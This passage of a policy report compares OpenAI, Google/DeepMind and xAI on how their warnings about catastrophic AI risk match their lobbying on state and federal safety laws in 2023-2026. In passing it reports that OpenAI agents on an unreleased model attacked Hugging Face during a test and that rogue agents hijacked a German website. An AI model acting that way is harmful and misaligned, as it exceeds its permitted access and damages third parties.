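In 2026 OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, backed both Illinois bills, SB 3444 with its liability shield and SB 315 with its audits. Supporting both would make sense for a company that mainly wanted predictable rules and fewer lawsuits, but one that mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes would have had little reason to support SB 3444.

Even so, backing SB 315 was a real change. Bordelon (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, usually a critic of OpenAI, was "pleasantly surprised" that it had endorsed mandatory audits. In June OpenAI also moved away from the idea behind SB 3444, writing that liability law should not contain "blanket safe harbors". The Illinois bill's liability shield had conditions, so the company could say it was never a blanket one.

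Lehane calls the wider strategy "reverse federalism," in which the states pass near-identical laws first and Congress later copies them. Bordelon described this as a backup plan that Lehane adopted because the industry's push for a favorable federal law was making no progress.

Such laws limit strict states as well as encouraging lax ones to do more. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said the state laws should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He also said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, which is why OpenAI backed audits in Massachusetts but not the state's proposed risk evaluations.

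In 2025 OpenAI used the patchwork argument to ask for fewer duties. In 2026 it used the same argument to ask for the same moderate duties everywhere, including an audit that California and New York do not require. This request would place a burden on OpenAI itself, which is enough for a policy score of +1 from the spring of 2026.

### The federal blueprint and the September call

OpenAI set out its federal proposal on June 2 in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that this was the day after Trump's executive order on AI security and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The main proposals were:

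- Large developers would undergo an annual audit of their compliance with the law and with their own safety frameworks.
- The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment to do it.
- Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' security, internal use of models and progress toward AI that improves itself.
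- Companies would have to protect unreleased models from theft and would face penalties for breaking the rules.
- Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

These duties are heavier than those in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the preemption clause would have a different effect from the one in the March 2025 proposals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* suggested that preemption in exchange for these duties could be the minimum acceptable deal if the details were good.

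OpenAI's blueprint proposed that companies report serious incidents "involving deployed models". Within weeks, in July, OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face during a test. The proposed rule would apparently not have covered the attack.

OpenAI then made a broader request, asking California on August 22 to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity (Goryachev, 2026). Companies rarely ask a state to tighten a law that already binds them. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

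Lehane's public explanation was slightly odd. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that he told people to expect "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI and said the threat came from open models, many of them Chinese. He said the remedy was to have "really superior models to fend them off". But OpenAI's own closed models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI sells the remedy he proposed.

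OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, and OpenAI had lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, since all four had already passed the legislature, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed two of them that same day. The bills cover how safety assessors are designated, standards for auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. None of them puts a new duty on OpenAI to reduce catastrophic risk. The August request would create such a duty, so it is better evidence of a change of mind than the better-known September statement.

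| Period | Belief | Policy | Gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | +1 (or 0) | 0 | Altman asked for licensing; earlier lobbying in Europe |
| 2024 | 2 | −1 | 2 | Letter against SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 1 (or 2) | −1 | 1 (or 2) | Asked for relief from state laws and a way around SB 53 |
| Spring to July 2026 | 2 | +1 | 0 | Backed SB 315's audits, and also SB 3444; federal blueprint |
| August 2026 onward | 2 | +1 | 0 | Asked to strengthen SB 53; called for mandatory national rules |

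### Which events could have caused the changes

Dates alone rule out several popular explanations of OpenAI's behavior.

| Event | Date | What it might explain | What it came too late to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round of $6.6 billion | October 2024 | Opposition to SB 1047, if investors were already pressing for it | Nothing, if talks had begun by August |
| Trump takes office | January 2025 | The switch from federal regulation to a voluntary bargain | Opposition to SB 1047 |
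| Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium | July 2025 | The turn to state legislatures | The request for relief in March 2025 |
| Recapitalization | October 2025 | Possibly the support for audits in 2026 | Opposition to SB 1047 and resistance to SB 53 |
| White House asks OpenAI to limit a release | June 2026 | The wish for a fixed federal testing process | The endorsement of SB 315 and the June blueprint |
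| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | The August request and the September call | The endorsement of SB 315 and the June blueprint |

The change of administration is the cause people mention most, and it explains the tone of the March 2025 proposals well. Lehane opened them with a line from one of Trump's executive orders. But OpenAI was willing to fight a state safety law without a sympathetic White House. Kwon opposed SB 1047 five months before Trump took office, while the Biden White House favored some regulation.

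The influence of investors is harder to judge. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 about six weeks before it closed the $6.6 billion round, and it asked Washington for relief less than three weeks before it announced a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. This fits an explanation based on investor pressure, but OpenAI raises money so often that almost any letter it sends will fall near a round, so the timing proves little. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for mandatory rules in September 2026, which counts against that explanation.

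The recapitalization of October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and holds about a quarter of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Accepting this internal check could have made OpenAI more willing to accept outside ones. The recapitalization could also have made it less willing, by freeing it to raise more money. Either way, both years of opposition came before the recapitalization.

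A change of policy staff explains little of OpenAI's shift in 2026, because Lehane asked for relief from state laws and later for mandatory rules. It may explain the company's harder bargaining in 2025, since Kwon signed the 2024 letter and Lehane has signed the main policy statements since March 2025.

The most neglected possible explanation is that the administration itself changed course. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. The request had no statutory basis, deadline or clear standard. The following month Lehane complained of "an undefined federal process". Under the blueprint, CAISI would have a fixed time to evaluate a model, and if it missed the deadline the company could release the model without penalty. A mandatory law of that kind could leave OpenAI freer than the informal arrangement did.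 That gives the company a selfish reason to want regulation, though a fair-minded lawyer would also recommend such a law.

Given its timing, the Hugging Face attack could plausibly have caused only the last change. The monitoring that OpenAI requested in August closely fits the incident, which strengthens the case for a link. The attack also brought a lot of bad publicity. Shortly before the September statement, Reuters reported that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and that company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks. A company in that position might ask for rules because the evidence had alarmed its leaders or because it wanted to look responsible.

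OpenAI says it reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". That would explain the change if the company had earlier called regulation premature, but in 2024 Kwon never said that the danger was too distant. He said that states were the wrong body to handle it, and more capable models do not make states any better at the job. Lehane says states should act until Congress does, but Congress had not acted in 2024 either.

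Tech Policy Press noted a similar problem with proposals that OpenAI published in 2026 as industrial policy. They included auditing regimes, incident reporting and wider access to computing power, and SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, contained versions of all three. By that summer OpenAI was also backing state laws that included audits, which makes it harder to argue that it had only ever objected to the state as the regulator. Its objection seems to have been flexible from the start, as motivated reasoning predicts. But its conclusion also changed, which motivated reasoning explains less well.

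### Leading the Future

While OpenAI was moving toward state safety laws, its president was helping to fund a campaign against some of the people who wrote them. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network planned to support friendly candidates of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It wants one national framework for AI that overrides state laws.

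The money came from Brockman and his wife Anna, not from OpenAI. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, cites federal filings showing that each gave $12.5 million, together about a third of the $75.8 million that the network's main super PAC had received by the end of June. On June 1, OpenAI distanced itself from outside political groups in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* quotes the line that when employees donate, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

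Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter rules and opposes the candidates the company's president was backing. If all political donations from OpenAI's staff counted as the company's position, OpenAI would have supported both sides.

OpenAI is less separate from Leading the Future than the statement implies. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the network and its affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. According to the report, people in AI policy circles also believe that he picked one of the network's two leaders. Because Lehane runs OpenAI's policy work, his help is better evidence of the company's preferences than Brockman's donations are. It is still too indirect to change the scores above, particularly for 2026,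 when the company was endorsing laws in its own name.

The contradiction was clearest in New York. On June 3 OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that listed the RAISE Act among the state laws it supported. That month Alex Bores, who wrote the act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The law OpenAI supported was much weaker than Bores's first draft, which may explain why an executive who disliked Bores could still like the law.

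The network's spending also peaked in the Bores race. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed federal filings for the Intercept and found that Leading the Future and its rival Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centers and jobs, which made the industry's support a burden for candidates in close races.

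Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept's findings. The super PAC had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

After the election both networks claimed success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed, with two races not yet called, and 10 among Public First's 17. These totals make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It mostly lost in competitive races, according to a WIRED count reported in the Daily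 Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most expensive failure was in South Carolina, where the network's Republican arm and a related committee supported Senator Darline Graham, as UA.News reported in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, so the defeats do not show that AI money made any candidate lose. But Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped Democrats in key races. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Wiener will be in the next Congress.

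Brockman may have had second thoughts. The New York Times reported that he backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the couple's total political giving for the cycle at $50 million, most of it to Republican campaigns.

### Whether the gap has closed

Under the scoring rule, OpenAI's gap closed when it endorsed SB 315. But the rule gives +1 both to a company that accepts an annual audit and to one that would let officials stop a release.

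OpenAI has not gone that far. Its June policy agenda does not address whether the government may halt a release, but under the blueprint it had published a day earlier, CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI found a serious danger, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, but could still release the model.

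This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the same document, where OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". In September Lehane went a little further and asked governments to establish shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them. In his examples of stopping, OpenAI made the decision itself, as it had when it paused some training that summer.

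There is a decent argument for waiting. CAISI is small, and an agency that can't yet test a model properly should not have the power to ban it. OpenAI makes roughly this argument in the blueprint when it asks Congress to add responsibilities gradually as CAISI gains staff and authority. But the company has not said what CAISI would have to achieve before it could be trusted with a veto, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would ever support giving it one.

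The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI left out of its own proposal. In July, before the bill was introduced, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that many provisions of the sponsors' proposal were "thoughtful and worthy of support", but he did not say whether the emergency power was one of them. Congress may force OpenAI to say whether it supports that power.

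## Google and Google DeepMind: warnings from the laboratory, policy from the parent company

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive both warns of catastrophe and answers for the company's lobbying, but at Google different people do these two jobs. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, signed the 2023 extinction statement and have kept warning since. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, sets out the company's views on regulation. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both companies, mostly talks about AI's benefits.

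Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not propose a comparable law in its place. In June 2026 it proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI. The proposal would put real duties on developers but includes no stated penalties.

### How the laboratory and the parent talk about risk

Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. The Future of Life Institute quotes him calling deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" and quotes Legg saying in 2025 that AI "can and should be regulated". Pichai told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

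The contrast continued in 2026. In January, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that shortages of memory chips might be a good thing if they slowed AI down. In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably a few years away. He said that nuclear and biological threats might soon emerge, and that people would need strong safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems. He was confident that researchers could solve the technical problems if they had enough time, but he thought the race between companies and countries was leaving them too little.

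In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Hassabis replied that it "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Within days, Pichai was promoting Google's work on health, weather forecasting and education. The Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant's AI efforts* reports that Google warned in its post about "missed use", meaning a failure to apply AI where it would help people.

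In *Sundar Pichai*, an October interview with Kantrowitz, Pichai said "it's reasonable to be worried" and admitted to "clear gaps" in research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. He expected common safety standards, independent evaluators and some regulation. But he said Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

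People closer to the research sounded less relaxed. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* cites a report from the same month by the firm Gladstone AI, which interviewed researchers at several companies. Most of them, including some from DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers may have meant its beginnings, while Pichai was talking about its final stage.

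Google's belief score is 1 because Pichai's warnings are too mild for a 2. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for handling dangerous models, covers extreme risks such as "rogue AI", but the Future of Life Institute finds that the company's other communications rarely mention them.

A coder who treated DeepMind as a separate company would give it a 2 for belief, but Google's lobbying would no longer count as DeepMind's, so DeepMind would have little or no gap. Google without DeepMind would also have a smaller gap, because it would have issued fewer warnings. The gap is clearest when the two count as one company, which is fair because Alphabet owns and controls DeepMind.

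### What Google has said in its own name

Google preferred light regulation well before SB 1047. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the company opposed classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" and argued that the law should target the applications other businesses build on them. After Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, Walker said the idea was worth exploring but favored spreading oversight across existing agencies, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. Under this approach, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, would have had a central role.

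According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would burden developers, stifle innovation and fragment regulation. In 2025 Google asked the Trump administration for federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards, and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Its lobbyists also supported preemption that year. Google did not pair any of this with support for a federal safety law as demanding as SB 1047, so its policy score is −1 for both years.

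Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, including the safety chapter, although Walker complained that the code and the AI Act could slow Europe's AI development. Meta refused to sign. Google's signature shows that it will accept detailed safety duties to comply with a law it can't avoid, but that is weaker support for regulation than asking for such a law.

### What a trade group's letter shows about its members

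Much of the evidence that Google opposed later state bills comes from trade associations. TechNet argued that SB 53 was too broad and that its disclosures could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, also opposed the bill. The Future of Life Institute says an unnamed group "with ties to Google" opposed New York's RAISE Act. Tech:NYC, which Google helped found, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also fought that act, and Google is a member of both.

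CCIA's lobbying covers much more than catastrophic risk. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of the projected saving would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

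CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonized national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A harmonized national law could be strict or require very little. Schruers had welcomed a White House framework in March that sought a "minimally burdensome" standard, which suggests he would accept a fairly light law.

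Members bear some responsibility for such positions because they pay for the lobbying and could leave. Apple quit the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed climate rules. But an association often takes a position that suits most of its members without asking each one. The Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, so Google's funding shows that Google approves of the group's general direction, but not that it approves of a particular letter.

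The size of the association matters too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a member opposes a bill, and a 90% chance that its association will write a letter of opposition if it does. If the member does not oppose the bill, the chance of a letter might be only 30% in a small association where the member is influential, but 70% in a large one. A letter from the small association then raises the chance that the member is opposed to 75%, while a letter from the large one raises it only to about 56%. This is why a letter from Tech:NYC, which Google co-founded, is stronger evidence of Google's position than one from TechNet.

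Counting letters makes the problem worse. Two associations that share many members may write to a legislature for the same reasons, so a second letter adds little evidence. One letter can also count against several companies, as one did over Illinois's SB 315. Lobbying disclosures often don't settle the matter, since they tend to list the bills a company worked on but not which side it took.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) says the company has supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 requires all three, and TechNet opposed it. Google doesn't name the laws it supported or say when it supported them. It may have disagreed with TechNet in private, or supported the laws once they were certain to pass. A public letter to California in the summer of 2025 would have made its position clear.

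### The proposed frontier AI regulatory organization

The June paper contains Google's main proposal, a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization, a name that makes it sound more like a government agency than it would be. Industry would fund it, a board of independent directors and company representatives would run it, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. Google modeled the proposal on organizations such as FINRA, which polices American brokerages, and the body that sets reliability rules for the electric grid.

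Google describes a system that would grow stricter over time:

1. A company becomes a member when it develops a frontier model, at first defined as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A test of dangerous abilities would later replace that threshold.
2. Each member publishes a safety framework and follows it.
3. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the developer attests to FARO that it followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
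4. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company kept to its framework.
5. Once FARO has developed technical standards, it could require audits of whether the models themselves meet them.

The early stages depend heavily on the companies. As with the Illinois audits, a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. Google would also limit auditors to a standard set of documents, let a company respond to findings before the auditor finalizes the report, and send the report to FARO in confidence. Security flaws can reasonably be kept secret, but the whole report would be confidential, so the public couldn't tell whether a company had failed.

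Google wants FARO to measure whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The frontier AI section of Google's paper doesn't mention loss of control, even though the paper draws on DeepMind's work and DeepMind's safety framework covers that risk. Google also writes that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits", which is close to what Pichai said in Paris. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. Google's omission of loss of control is a good example of this.

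Hassabis published a plan for a similar body a month later, and it differs from the company's in ways that match his stated worries.

| | Google's paper, June 2026 | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to look for | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Before a release | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | The developer shares the model for testing up to 30 days ahead, at first voluntarily |
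| At a later stage | Audits against technical standards "could be required" | A frontier model must pass the tests to enter the US market |
| Slowing development | Not proposed | The body could coordinate a slowdown among laboratories |

His slowdown provision resembles a proposal from that July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A power to coordinate a slowdown would help a laboratory that fears racing ahead but does not want to stop alone.

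Hassabis's plan would eventually be stricter than Google's, but it starts with voluntary testing. Axios contrasts it with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear schedule for making the rules mandatory. Hassabis hoped the rules would become mandatory soon after the tests were shown to work, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

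FINRA's record gives some reason for doubt. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk firms, although the consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved the label. A former enforcement chief said some large brokerages found paying occasional fines cheaper than complying. An equally lenient AI regulator would be more dangerous, because a fine can't undo a catastrophe.

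### Whether the proposal closes the gap

Google's proposal meets some of the conditions for a substitute. It names duties, applies them to the developers that matter and addresses several catastrophic risks. The duties resemble those in the California and New York disclosure laws, plus an annual audit, as in Illinois. They are much lighter than SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

Google's main omission is penalties. It doesn't say what would happen to a company that lied in its attestation, failed an audit or released a model without attesting. It may intend some sanctions, since it describes bodies such as FINRA as writing and enforcing "binding rules". *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) favors this kind of regulator but calls enforcement the least developed part of such proposals.

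Thomas thinks a statute would have to make membership mandatory and the rules binding. He would also give the supervising agency its own power to impose large fines and suspend models already in use. He wants independent board members to outnumber industry members by two or three, compared with 12 to 10 at FINRA. Google promises both kinds of members but doesn't specify the proportion, so companies could hold a majority. FARO could become a strong regulator with these additions, but Google hasn't asked for them.

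The proposal therefore isn't a binding substitute of similar strength. It still improves Google's record, because the company now says in its own name what developers should have to do. Pielemeier and colleagues also find that Google takes no explicit position on preemption in the proposal, so it isn't openly demanding the repeal of state laws in return. Google says only that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security.

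| Period | Belief | Policy | Gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 (a strict coder: −1) | 0 (or 1) | Sought lighter treatment of general-purpose models in the EU |
| 2024 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Opposed SB 1047 |
| 2025 to May 2026 | 1 | −1, partly indirect | 1 | Supported preemption without comparable duties; trade groups fought state bills |
| June 2026 onward | 1 | 0 (a strict coder: −1) | 0 (or 1) | Proposed FARO, with no stated penalties; CCIA still wants one national standard |

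Google scores 0, or neutral, for the last period because the known resistance to state laws after June comes from a trade group, CCIA. A strict coder would attribute CCIA's position to Google and reject FARO as a substitute, which would leave a gap of 1. Google's case is weaker than OpenAI's from the same year because OpenAI endorsed an actual bill with mandatory audits.

### DeepMind's place inside Alphabet

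Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the laboratory's leaders had spent years seeking more independence. They had discussed options including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

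DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent company's business. For years it faced no pressure to add to Google's profits, but Albergotti describes it as now central to the company's main products. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced on August 5 that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day control. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and answers to Pichai.

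*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed model delays and several prominent departures. In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai emphasized instead that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and could now give AI's future his full attention. As Alphabet's chief scientist, Hassabis now issues his warnings as an officer of the parent company. But he no longer runs the daily work of the laboratory, so he may have less say over what the laboratory builds and when it releases it.

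Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have final control of the company. Most of their Alphabet shares carry ten votes each, so together they hold a majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the equity. Brin has become more involved in developing Gemini and has pushed to direct resources toward recursive self-improvement, according to Business Insider reporting cited by Hindustan Times. Hassabis says this technology will need robust safeguards.

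Google also owns part of Anthropic and plans to invest up to $40 billion in it, as Bonk reports. In 2025, The New York Times reported, based on court documents, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seats. Google profits when Anthropic grows, so its stake would offset a little of what it lost from a law that helped Anthropic at Google's expense. But Google already owned part of Anthropic when it opposed SB 1047 and when it supported preemption, and it still took a different position from Anthropic on both.

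## xAI: an owner who warns of extinction and a company that says little on policy

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, warns that AI could cause human extinction. He was calling it an existential threat in 2014, and he publicly backed SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. But xAI itself has taken almost no positions on laws aimed at catastrophic risk, which is the main reason it has no gap under the scoring rule.

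### What Musk has said about the danger

In 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI, Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. In 2017, Zuckerberg answered a question about Musk by calling doomsday talk irresponsible.

In March 2023, as Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right*, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier that month, so he was asking the leading laboratories to wait while he prepared to compete with them.

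That September he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In October 2024, at a summit in Saudi Arabia, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, according to the Future of Life Institute. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* says this was his estimate of the chance of human extinction, but "goes bad" could also cover lesser disasters.

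Musk's tone varied more in 2026. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he feared a "Terminator outcome". He was more fatalistic in a July interview, recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). By mid-September he was calling the danger "very significant at this point". *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him adding that people should believe the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI when they call their own models very dangerous.

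Fatalism could explain why Musk fears AI but doesn't lobby, though his support for a safety law and a slowdown counts against it. In 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, not humans, but someone who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to support either measure.

The company says much less about extreme risks than its owner does. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that xAI's corporate communications did not share information about these risks. That finding is slightly too harsh, since xAI published a risk management framework that August covering malicious use and loss of control. A belief score of 1 fits a company that rarely discusses the danger, though a coder who gave the framework full weight could justify a 2.

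### What xAI has signed and whom it has sued

In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. It objected to the rest, and said the copyright provisions in particular went too far.

xAI took no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or federal preemption in 2025. It signed the White House accord in September 2026, as the other four companies did. Its lawsuits reveal more about what it objects to.

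The first suit concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint objects to a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and in July Columbia University's Knight Institute filed a brief defending the law (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

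On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports xAI's central claim that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the state was forcing the company to redesign its system to match the state's views. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado replaced the law in May.

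Neither law concerns catastrophic risk, so opposing them does not lower xAI's policy score. SB 53 took effect on the same day as AB 2013 and also requires disclosures, yet xAI is not known to have challenged it. This and its choice in Europe suggest that xAI objects more to revealing its training data and to rules about what its chatbot may say than to safety duties.

Its legal arguments could still damage safety laws. Like Colorado's law, SB 1047, which Musk supported, rested on a duty of reasonable care. If courts accepted that building a model is a form of speech, and that a state therefore can't make a developer redesign one, other companies could use the ruling to challenge a law requiring safeguards against weapons. A court might distinguish the two cases, since states have a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths. The complaint against Colorado also cited White House orders against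 state AI laws and the danger of a patchwork, according to PYMNTS. That argument would apply equally to SB 1047.

Musk might say that the Colorado case is related to catastrophe. He has long argued that training an AI to repeat approved opinions teaches it to lie, and that a powerful AI that lies is deadly. That reasoning would make the lawsuit consistent with his fears, though xAI based its case on constitutional rights.

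### How much an owner's posts reveal

Musk's support for SB 1047 consisted of a post on X. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote in August 2024, but he concluded that California "should probably pass" the bill (Future of Life Institute). Anthropic and OpenAI sent signed letters that legislators could hold them to, whereas a post by an owner does not commit him or his company to a position.

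Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, writing only "Dario is right." Altman agreed the same day and, unlike Musk, promised to admit outside evaluators, as AFP reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Grech complains that neither man defended the idea after President Trump rejected it, although Musk repeated his warning about the danger on a podcast that week.

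Two months later a Democratic congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Musk, who had asked for a pause himself in 2023, replied "It's a Brave New World", according to Rediff's *Brave new world*. His reply could be approval or mockery.

Even on business matters, Musk's posts and the company's filings can differ. In March 2026 he posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many staff left. SpaceX, its parent company, left this out of its filing to sell shares, and Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an outside investor group complained. Lawyers check a share filing because a false statement in it can bring lawsuits, but nobody needs to check a post about a safety bill. Such a post is therefore better evidence of what Musk thinks than of what xAI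 will do.

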